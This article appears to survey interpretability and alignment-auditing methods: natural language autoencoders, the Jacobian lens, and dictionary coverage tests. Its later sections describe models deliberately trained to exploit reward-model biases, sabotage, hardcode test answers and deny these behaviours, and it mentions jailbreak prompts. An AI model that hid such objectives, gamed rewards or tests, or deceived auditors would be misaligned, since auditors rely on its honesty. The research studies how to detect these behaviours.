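This objective doesn't require the text to be readable English or true. A fresh copy of the model has never been given an activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off at random points and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there, and both copies learn from these guesses. Later, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from departing from this style. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers wrote garbled text even as the reconstruction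 improved.

### What the descriptions get wrong

The warm start alone typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and full training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 explain roughly the same share, although the models and layers differ. Each further gain takes many more training steps, since the score grows with the logarithm of their number.

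Text has advantages over a dictionary because nobody has to work out what a latent means, and a description can name a particular coffee shop without needing an entry for it. Anthropic already uses these autoencoders when it audits models before release.

Many of the claims in these descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. In the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

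An experiment with Opus 4.6 gives some evidence that the descriptions capture information the model uses. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model usually completes the couplet with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the real activation. When the added vector was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and about half of them rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead.

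However, when the researchers replaced Opus 4.6's activation with the whole vector reconstructed from the edited text, the model did not change its rhyme. The same test worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. They say this hasn't been a barrier in their audits so far, but an audit that relies on descriptions would have trouble noticing information that is missing from all of them. The 20% to 40% of variance left unexplained may or may not contain such information.

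### Carthage

The warm start creates another problem, because the descriptions could just repeat Claude's ideas about what models think. Two researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, by changing the explanations used for the warm start. They first added the same sentence to every explanation: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed."

After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its descriptions with this sentence. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of the 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the reconstructor work out which activation to rebuild. When the researchers instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into its explanations, only 2 of 1,000 descriptions still mentioned the city at the end of training, and neither expressed any fondness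 for it.

So training removes irrelevant additions. It does much less about falsehoods that vary with the text. In a third experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write explanations consisting of false statements about each passage, and compared the result with an ordinary autoencoder. Another Claude model judged what share of the claims were true of the passage:

| | Ordinary explanations | False explanations |
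|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after training | 70% | 68% |
| True claims after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

An autoencoder whose claims were more than 99% false explained almost as much variance as the ordinary one. The ordinary autoencoder's claims also became less accurate as it explained more variance.

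This is partly because Claude still quoted the last word of each passage correctly, even when told to make everything up. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each explanation, which describes the last word, explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also have worked as a code. If every passage about baking came with a description of dogs, the reconstructor could learn to turn "dogs" into a baking activation.

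Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the researchers used a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for it. The descriptions for Opus 4.6 are much more accurate, even though the Opus autoencoder explains less of the variance (61%) than Qwen's.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness is inherent in the test. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description may still be false. Someone at a station can find the right passenger from the words "the man with the violin", even if the case he is carrying holds a trumpet.

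They apply the same caution to experiments that edit a description and observe a change in behaviour. Such an experiment shows that the edited vector affects the model's choice, but not that the original activation was a belief, a plan or anything else named in the verbalizer's description.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) measured the gap between identifying and describing. The test used one of the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and conversations between people and chatbots. It treated the verbalizer's own description as the true account and used the reconstructor to compare accounts. The account whose reconstruction was closer in direction to the real activation won.

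The true account won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then had another model alter one, two or four claims in the true account while leaving nearly all the words unchanged. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The true account beat these altered versions only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When a single claim was altered, it won 60% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%.

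The geometry shows why. The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the existing miss. Treating these small angles as distances on a flat surface, the new miss is about

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}.$$

The false word added about 0.06 degrees, far too little for the training signal to penalize reliably. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees on average, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to harmless rewording than to a false claim.

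A serious weakness of the test is that it assumes the original account is true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that 93% of the claims from the released verbalizer for the same model were contradicted or unsupported by the source text. Many of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor either one. That would make the result less informative about the reconstructor, but it would not make the descriptions more trustworthy. The test also covered only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, not claims about what the model intends.

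In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims in a released Qwen autoencoder's descriptions with false alternatives. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

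In small artificial settings where the right answers were known, Dingeto also found private codes: false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Evidence from larger models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, and Denamganaï found that paraphrases by an outside model also did little damage.

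### Changing the training signal

Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They trace part of the problem to the squared error. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible expected error for a reconstruction of length 1 is

$$2 - 2\|\mu\|_2.$$

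A description can therefore convey information without lowering the best expected error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left still average to zero, so the best expected error is 2 with or without the description.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. Suppose the true direction is right, and noise has moved the copy halfway towards up. Right and up look equally likely from the copy alone. The word "horizontal" now rules out up, which lowers the error. The verbalizer's reward sums the errors over many noise levels, from nearly clean copies to almost pure noise.

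To check whether the descriptions were still useful, Lek and colleagues had another language model answer questions about the source text from the description alone:

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Same, Flow-NLA | Correct answers, standard | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
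| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

This is a real improvement and loses almost no useful information, but most of the claims still lack support. The new reward is higher for text that helps predict the activation, and a false claim can still do that.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims directly. Working with Qwen3-8B, they had a language model check the verbalizer's statements during a short final stage of training, which made the claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false.

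They also expand the verbalizer's input from the standard one layer at one token to 28 layers, plus a weighted mixture of the activations at earlier tokens. The combined changes helped on most of their tests, some of which measure information that Qwen3-8B extracts from a text but can't report. For example, Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the essay itself. So descriptions with many errors can still contain information that is hard to get in other ways.

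All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and how the model had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace such information with whatever contributes more to the variance.

Dingeto's remedy changes the model under study by adding small predictors during training that keep chosen facts readable from its activations. In a 160-million-parameter model, a new verbalizer then stated those facts correctly about 45% of the time, compared with almost never without the predictors. An independent probe could also check the verbalizer's claims. As with dictionaries for a single subject, though, someone has to know in advance what to look for.

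### One direction for every token

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens as a way to find what a model is in a position to say, whether or not it is about to say it. The lens is not designed to reconstruct the activation.

Suppose someone changes an activation slightly at one layer. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final residual stream, both at that token and at later ones. For a very small change, a matrix called the Jacobian describes the result. The researchers average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

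$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The model's matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction at layer $\ell$ that corresponds to one token. An activation with a large component along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later.

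The lens directly estimates a disposition, but only its average. If moving along a direction raises the score for "Paris" by 2 in every context, the average effect is 2. If it raises the score by 4 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 4 in the rest, the average is zero, and the lens misses an effect twice as strong. The lens also has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write, although the researchers describe extensions for some of these.

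The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough of these token directions could produce practically any activation. The researchers define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of token directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They chose about 25 because beyond that point, adding another token direction typically improves the fit no more than adding a random one.

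The J-space would make a poor dictionary, because it never explains more than 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

### A small part of a concept

The researchers tested how much that small part matters by splitting the model's representations of particular concepts. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to talk about a concept, recorded its activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part, made from 16 token directions, accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the resulting vector's variance.

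They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and to name it. Before it answered, they replaced its chosen item with another from the same category, such as soccer with rugby. The swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. Swapping the J-space parts succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the remaining part of each vector, roughly 93% of it, succeeded in 5%. That small effect disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space.

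The researchers scaled every change to the same size, so these figures need careful interpretation. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so the scaling gave it nearly four times its normal weight relative to the rest. The experiment shows that the J-space directions are far more effective for their size, but not that they produce most of the effect at their natural strength. The result is also partly circular, because the method picks directions for their effect on the model's output.

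The results on reasoning are harder to explain away. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without writing "spider". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 90 questions with a hidden middle step, swapping the J-space part of that step changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in 28% of trials, or 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed.

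### What remains without the J-space

The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active token directions at every position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was already likely to output next. Sonnet 4.5 continued ordinary text much as before. Even under the heaviest suppression, it could still judge sentiment and grammar, find answers in a passage and do well on multiple-choice questions.

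The model did much worse at tasks that required it to work something out silently and then use the result. Its accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell nearly to zero, and its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets dropped well below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school maths problems fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps held information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

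One experiment separates the two kinds of processing within a single passage. While Sonnet 4.5 read Spanish text, the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text.

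In another case, the lens did not show information that the model was using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with line breaks at the right width, so it must keep track of line length in some form. While it was writing the passage, no numbers appeared among the lens's top tokens. They appeared only when the researchers asked how long a line was.

This limits how useful the lens is for safety. The researchers warn that a misaligned behaviour, if practised enough, might run outside the J-space, as line breaking does. In a related result, Viswanath reports that Llama-70B denied noticing concepts injected outside the J-space, though they still affected its behaviour.

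It is still uncertain how widely the findings hold. Anthropic published outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, including a replication of some of the results on an open-weight model by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-space picks out something significant, whether or not it resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that an older, simpler method, which applies $W_U$ directly to the activation, ranked the right answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. This failure may be weak evidence about Claude, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the test used at most 150 sequences to estimate the Jacobian.

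### Why variance and function come apart

The researchers behind the Jacobian lens found that the next MLP amplifies J-space directions by up to about ten times as much as random ones. As a rough illustration, suppose the J-space part of a concept has 6.5% of the variance and a gain of 10, and the rest has a gain of 1. Variance grows with the square of the gain, so the J-space part's share of the output is

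$$\frac{0.065 \times 10^2}{0.065 \times 10^2 + 0.935 \times 1^2} \approx 87\%.$$

This example shows how a dictionary could explain 93% of a concept's variance and still miss most of its effect on the next step. It is not an estimate for Sonnet, because real MLPs are nonlinear and the gain varies by layer.

It is just as easy to read too much into a high score from the autoencoders. A large share of an activation's variance reflects the current word and the general subject, so most of a description's score can come from getting those two right, even if everything else in it is wrong. If the score rises from 70% to 80%, the description might now include the one fact an auditor needs, or it might only describe the current word better.

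Which method covers more of the model therefore depends on the question. The J-space is probably more useful for finding out what Claude is silently reasoning about, despite its 10%. But it can miss information that the model is plainly using, such as line lengths or the grammar of a Spanish sentence.

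## Testing dictionaries against answers known in advance

Variance explained and loss recovered are only indirect evidence of coverage, because nobody has a list of the features that a complete dictionary for Claude or GPT-4 would contain. In a few settings, though, researchers know in advance some of what a method should find, so they can count what it finds and what it misses. A model that predicts chess moves has to keep track of the pieces, a set of harmful requests comes with labels, and people who train a model to misbehave know what they taught it.

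### Chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two small transformers trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million chess games between people and the other from 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The training data never showed the board, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the position from either model's activations. So both models represent the board, and anyone who knows the rules can write down much of what a dictionary should contain.

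For chess, the basic list has 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, such as "there is a white knight on f3". For Othello, which has two colours of disc, the list has 128. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers. They then turned each latent into a detector that is "on" when the latent exceeds some fraction $t$ of its maximum strength.

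They scored detectors with F1, a standard measure that combines precision $P$ (the share of detections that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of true cases detected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Coverage is the best F1 that any single latent achieves on a property, averaged over the list $G$ of properties:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\;\max_{i,\,t}\;F_1(\text{latent } i \text{ at threshold } t;\; g).$$

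Board reconstruction tests latents in combination. Using 1,000 games, the researchers recorded which properties each latent detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they counted a property as present whenever any latent recorded for it was active, then scored the resulting board against the real one, again using F1. The table gives the best scores.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
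|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Feature splitting could produce the large gap between coverage and reconstruction. Suppose one latent detects a knight on f3 during the opening and another detects it later in the game. If each activates in half the cases and never when the knight is absent, each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the best F1 is 0.67. Together they detect every case, so reconstruction is perfect. Latents for common arrangements of several pieces would have a similar effect, because they are precise about each piece but miss it in other arrangements.

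A coverage of 0.48 could come from perfect latents for about half the properties and useless ones for the rest, or from mediocre latents for all of them, so it isn't the share of properties the dictionary found. The scores for the two games also aren't comparable, because a latent that was always on would score higher in Othello than in chess. Over a whole Othello game, about half the squares are full on average, so a given square holds a disc of a given colour roughly a quarter of the time. An always-on latent would therefore have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.4, not far below the Othello dictionary's 0.52. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties are true at once, so an always-on latent would average less than 0.1, and the chess dictionary's 0.48 is much further above that baseline.

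The linear probes recover nearly all of the board from the activations, so the shortfall comes from the dictionary or from how the researchers read it. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a different rule for combining latents could give quite different results. Their rule excludes any latent with a precision below 0.95, even if several such latents together would identify a piece.

Dictionaries with 8,192 latents scored no better than those with 4,096 on sparsity and loss recovered, the usual measures of fit, but they had better coverage and reconstruction. If the same is true of language models, a wider dictionary may add some features that its published scores don't reflect.

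The main weakness of coverage is that people choose the list of properties. The researchers also tried strategic properties such as pins, which they selected from their knowledge of chess and from earlier work on AlphaZero, and scores varied widely between properties. Even the basic list could easily have been wrong, because the models mostly track whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. A latent for "my knight on f3" would be a poor detector of a white knight when it is Black's turn. The researchers avoided this problem by using only positions just before White moves. They could do so because earlier work had found how the models represent pieces, but nobody has done that work for most concepts in a language model.

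### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test using a concept of more practical interest, whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. They studied layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using public Gemma Scope dictionaries and some that they trained further.

The team mixed harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another, then made both kinds harder to recognise. They added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get round a model's safeguards, to some harmful requests. They made other prompts harmless while keeping the alarming words, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others with different datasets, jailbreaks and ways of making alarming prompts harmless.

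This second set matters because a probe can do well on familiar prompts by learning a coincidental pattern in the data. The team expected dictionaries to help because a probe limited to a few latents is less able to learn such patterns, so it should generalise better if the latents match the model's real concepts.

The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training prompts. Probes using about 20 latents could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

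The team also trained linear probes on the reconstructions, which tests what survives the dictionary without requiring any one latent to match the concept. These probes lost the following amounts relative to probes on the raw activations:

| Dictionary | Training prompts | New prompts, same kinds | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, further trained on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

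The loss is negligible on familiar kinds of prompt. On unfamiliar kinds, the original dictionary's reconstruction gives the wrong ranking for about one pair in 20, compared with about one in 1,000 for the raw activations. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed nearly all of this difference.

Smith and colleagues take the result as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. That is probably right, but a probe can also fail because it learned a shortcut that the reconstruction made available on the training prompts. The reconstruction might then still contain the information, along a direction that the probe did not learn to use because the shortcut was enough.

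One suspected problem was the dictionaries' training text. Google had trained the chat versions of Gemma Scope on general text formatted as user messages, without any of the model's own replies. Further training on real chats closed only about half the gap between the latent-based probes and the linear probe. Training from scratch on chats worked no better, nor did resetting some latents to free them for new features or adding the harmful and harmless prompts to the training text.

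The team could not determine why the latents did so badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no neat latent for it. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant concepts, or have them only in a distorted form. It may also have good latents for incidental patterns in the data, and a sparse probe would then be as likely to choose those as the real signal. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, only some of which involve a gap in coverage.

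The dictionaries did help in one way. While looking for latents that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, the team found one that responded to question marks. All the harmful prompts were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main test, which presumably made the linear probe more robust too.

### A change of priorities at Google DeepMind

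After this work, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They said their own result would not have been enough to justify the change, but other groups had reported similar failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE probes had no consistent advantage over simple baselines, and that simpler methods matched the dictionaries' apparent success at spotting accidental patterns in data. Other researchers had found that SAEs did poorly at steering models and at removing dangerous knowledge.

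The decision reflected a pragmatic view of what interpretability is for. Smith and colleagues doubted that current SAEs were close to finding a model's true concepts, and weren't sure that such concepts exist. But they thought an imperfect approximation could still be valuable if it helped people detect deception or debug a strange failure. They therefore wanted to test methods on tasks that can be described without mentioning interpretability, to see whether a method does something that a well-made simple baseline can't. On this view, it may be sensible to accept a lower-quality dictionary if it takes less compute.

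The team planned instead to compare versions of a model and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It kept SAEs as one of its tools, mainly for exploration, and still thought their limitations were worth studying further.

This standard is reasonable for deciding what to work on, but it measures usefulness, not coverage. A linear probe can detect harmful intent better than a dictionary while covering no other concept. The probe also needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept.

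### Looking for unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs by distinguishing between known and unknown concepts. The tasks where SAEs had failed, such as detecting a given concept or steering a model towards it, used concepts specified in advance. They argue that SAEs are much better suited to discovering concepts that nobody knows yet.

Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about text. Researchers start with news headlines and the number of readers each one attracted. They train an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines, select the latents that best predict readership, and have a language model describe what those latents respond to, such as "surprise". A language model can then label new headlines for surprise, and the researchers can check whether surprise predicts readership. Hypotheses found this way were more often statistically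 significant than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

SAEs can be expected to do better at discovery than at detection. A detector that uses a reconstruction is at a disadvantage because the reconstruction can't contain more information about a concept than the original activation. Discovery can still work with an unreliable latent because the later check doesn't use the latent. If the "surprise" latent fails to activate on half of the surprising headlines, the hypothesis can still be correct, and the check will confirm it.

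However, the check can only reject bad hypotheses, not supply one about a concept that has no latent in the dictionary. Discovery can therefore survive absorption but depends heavily on coverage. The question-mark latent in DeepMind's data fits Peng and colleagues' account well, since nobody had been looking for question marks. But Kantamneni and colleagues' baselines suggest that such discoveries can also be made without SAEs.

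### The model with a hidden objective

Alignment audits also aim to discover unknown concepts. Investigators look for unwanted behaviour without knowing what it might be. Researchers test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing who finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up the best-known test of this kind in 2025.

In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, the target is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. An auditor wins by discovering that the model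 is exploiting what it takes to be known flaws in reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the objective, and that the auditors' tools included SAEs. But people can't play the same game twice, so it is hard to measure what a particular tool contributes. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early idea, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both important to winning.

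However, those agents succeeded only when their SAE was trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, and failed when it was trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the SAE had mainly served as an elaborate way of searching the training data. The failure also means that a dictionary can lack a concept an auditor needs simply because its training text never mentioned it.

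In their own test, published in May 2026, they trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (which describes activations in words) on general text without the invented documents. They gave an auditing agent different combinations of tools, and the SAE didn't reliably help in any of them. It had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

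Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause even without access to the training data. A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that labelled the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study by name.

The verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study, an advantage the SAE didn't have. An auditor of a real model could use the same advantage, so the test is a fair comparison of practical tools. But it doesn't show that a list of latents is inherently less able to represent the concept than words are.

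The result also depended on the details of the experiment. Autoencoders trained at a later layer often produced references to particular biases but not to reward models. When agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is the kind the autoencoder provides, though they calibrated the rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

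The autoencoder also did not significantly increase how many of the model's 47 trained biases the agents found. It did help them connect a bias they had already seen to its cause. An auditor who understands the cause can predict further biases and test for them, so in practice this may be more useful than a longer list.

### Recall over planted behaviours

Planted behaviours suggest a simple measure of coverage for a whole audit. If researchers plant $m$ behaviours and an auditor finds $f$ of them, then

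$$\text{recall} = \frac{f}{m}.$$

This measure counts dispositions directly, which variance explained does not. It also applies to dictionaries, verbal descriptions and plain conversation, which have no other common scale.

Most published figures come from very few behaviours. One of Anthropic's 2025 agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, so the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent caught all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. A method that catches only 37% of such models would have a 5% chance of catching all three. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment, so they were probably easy to catch.

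*AuditBench* is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and hardcoding the answers to programming tests. They planted each behaviour using two kinds of training data and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The data was either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or 40,000 documents describing tests in which the behaviour had supposedly appeared. The researchers then trained each model on examples of good denials, and in the stronger version they also penalised confessions.

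An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that someone else began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
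| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only send text to the model and read its output. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Tools that use the model's internals helped somewhat on the easiest type, averaging a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger concealment training, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

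The SAEs did poorly partly because of how the agent used them. Its tool listed the strongest latents on 50 general questions, after another model had filtered out those that seemed incoherent or merely grammatical. On a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 when it also saw the SAE's latents about AI governance. Continuing raw text with a helper model raised the count from 1 to 15. On a model that hardcoded answers, the SAE produced latents about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. The dictionary wasn't missing the relevant latent in this case, and a more capable agent might have followed it up.

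For other behaviours, the tools that use the model's internals probably failed because the 50 general questions did not trigger the behaviour. None of these tools helped the agent find one planted behaviour, which was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent instead had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

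### Planted and natural behaviours

The purpose of planting behaviours is to estimate how well an audit would find problems that arose by accident. *AuditBench* itself gives a strong reason for doubting such estimates. The same 14 behaviours were more than twice as easy to find when planted with documents and the milder concealment training (51.3%, averaged over all the tools) as when planted with conversations and the stronger training (22.2%). If a share $w$ of natural behaviours were like the easy group and the rest like the hard group, average recall would be

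$$0.513\,w + 0.222\,(1-w).$$

Nobody knows $w$, and natural behaviours may not resemble either group.

The ranking of tools also changed. Continuing raw text succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained with documents, probably because those models had learned their behaviour from raw text. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 made the agent perform worse.

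Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because researchers add them through brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of the model's representations, whereas a behaviour that emerged over all of training might be more spread out. But planted behaviours can also be harder to find, because researchers often train the model to hide them, while a model that flatters users naturally would not usually have been trained to deny it. The sizes of both effects are unknown.

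Recall also doesn't count false alarms. An agent that gets ten guesses can succeed while being wrong nine times, and the agent that found 7 of 10 behaviours did so by producing many suspicious conversations for a person to read. Like the chess properties, the behaviours come from a list someone wrote, so recall measures how well auditors find the kinds of problem researchers have already imagined.

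Llama 3.3 also had quirks before anyone planted any, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove them. Agents got no credit for finding these original quirks. The benchmark therefore can't show how many there were or what share the agents found, which is what an auditor of a real model would most want to know.

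## How many contexts a model responds to, and what a sample can show

Nobody can list every behaviour of a real model, so testers sample contexts and estimate what they have missed. They can estimate the frequency of common behaviours well if the sampled contexts resemble those in which the model will be used. Rare behaviours are much harder to estimate because there are far more contexts than anyone could try.

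### The number of possible contexts

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}.$$

A service that answered a billion queries a day for a century would handle fewer than $10^{14}$ texts. Counting combinations of latents gives a smaller number, but one still far too large to check. If a dictionary has 16,384 latents and exactly 60 are active on a token, the number of possible combinations is

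$$\binom{16{,}384}{60} \approx 10^{171},$$

even without considering how strongly each latent is active.

Neither figure is a count of a model's dispositions. Nearly all of the $10^{4{,}699}$ texts are random strings of tokens, and a model probably responds to most of them in a few similar ways. Most combinations of latents never occur, since a latent for closing brackets in Python is unlikely to be active alongside one for medieval French poetry. A single disposition, such as answering in French when the user writes in French, can apply in an enormous number of contexts.

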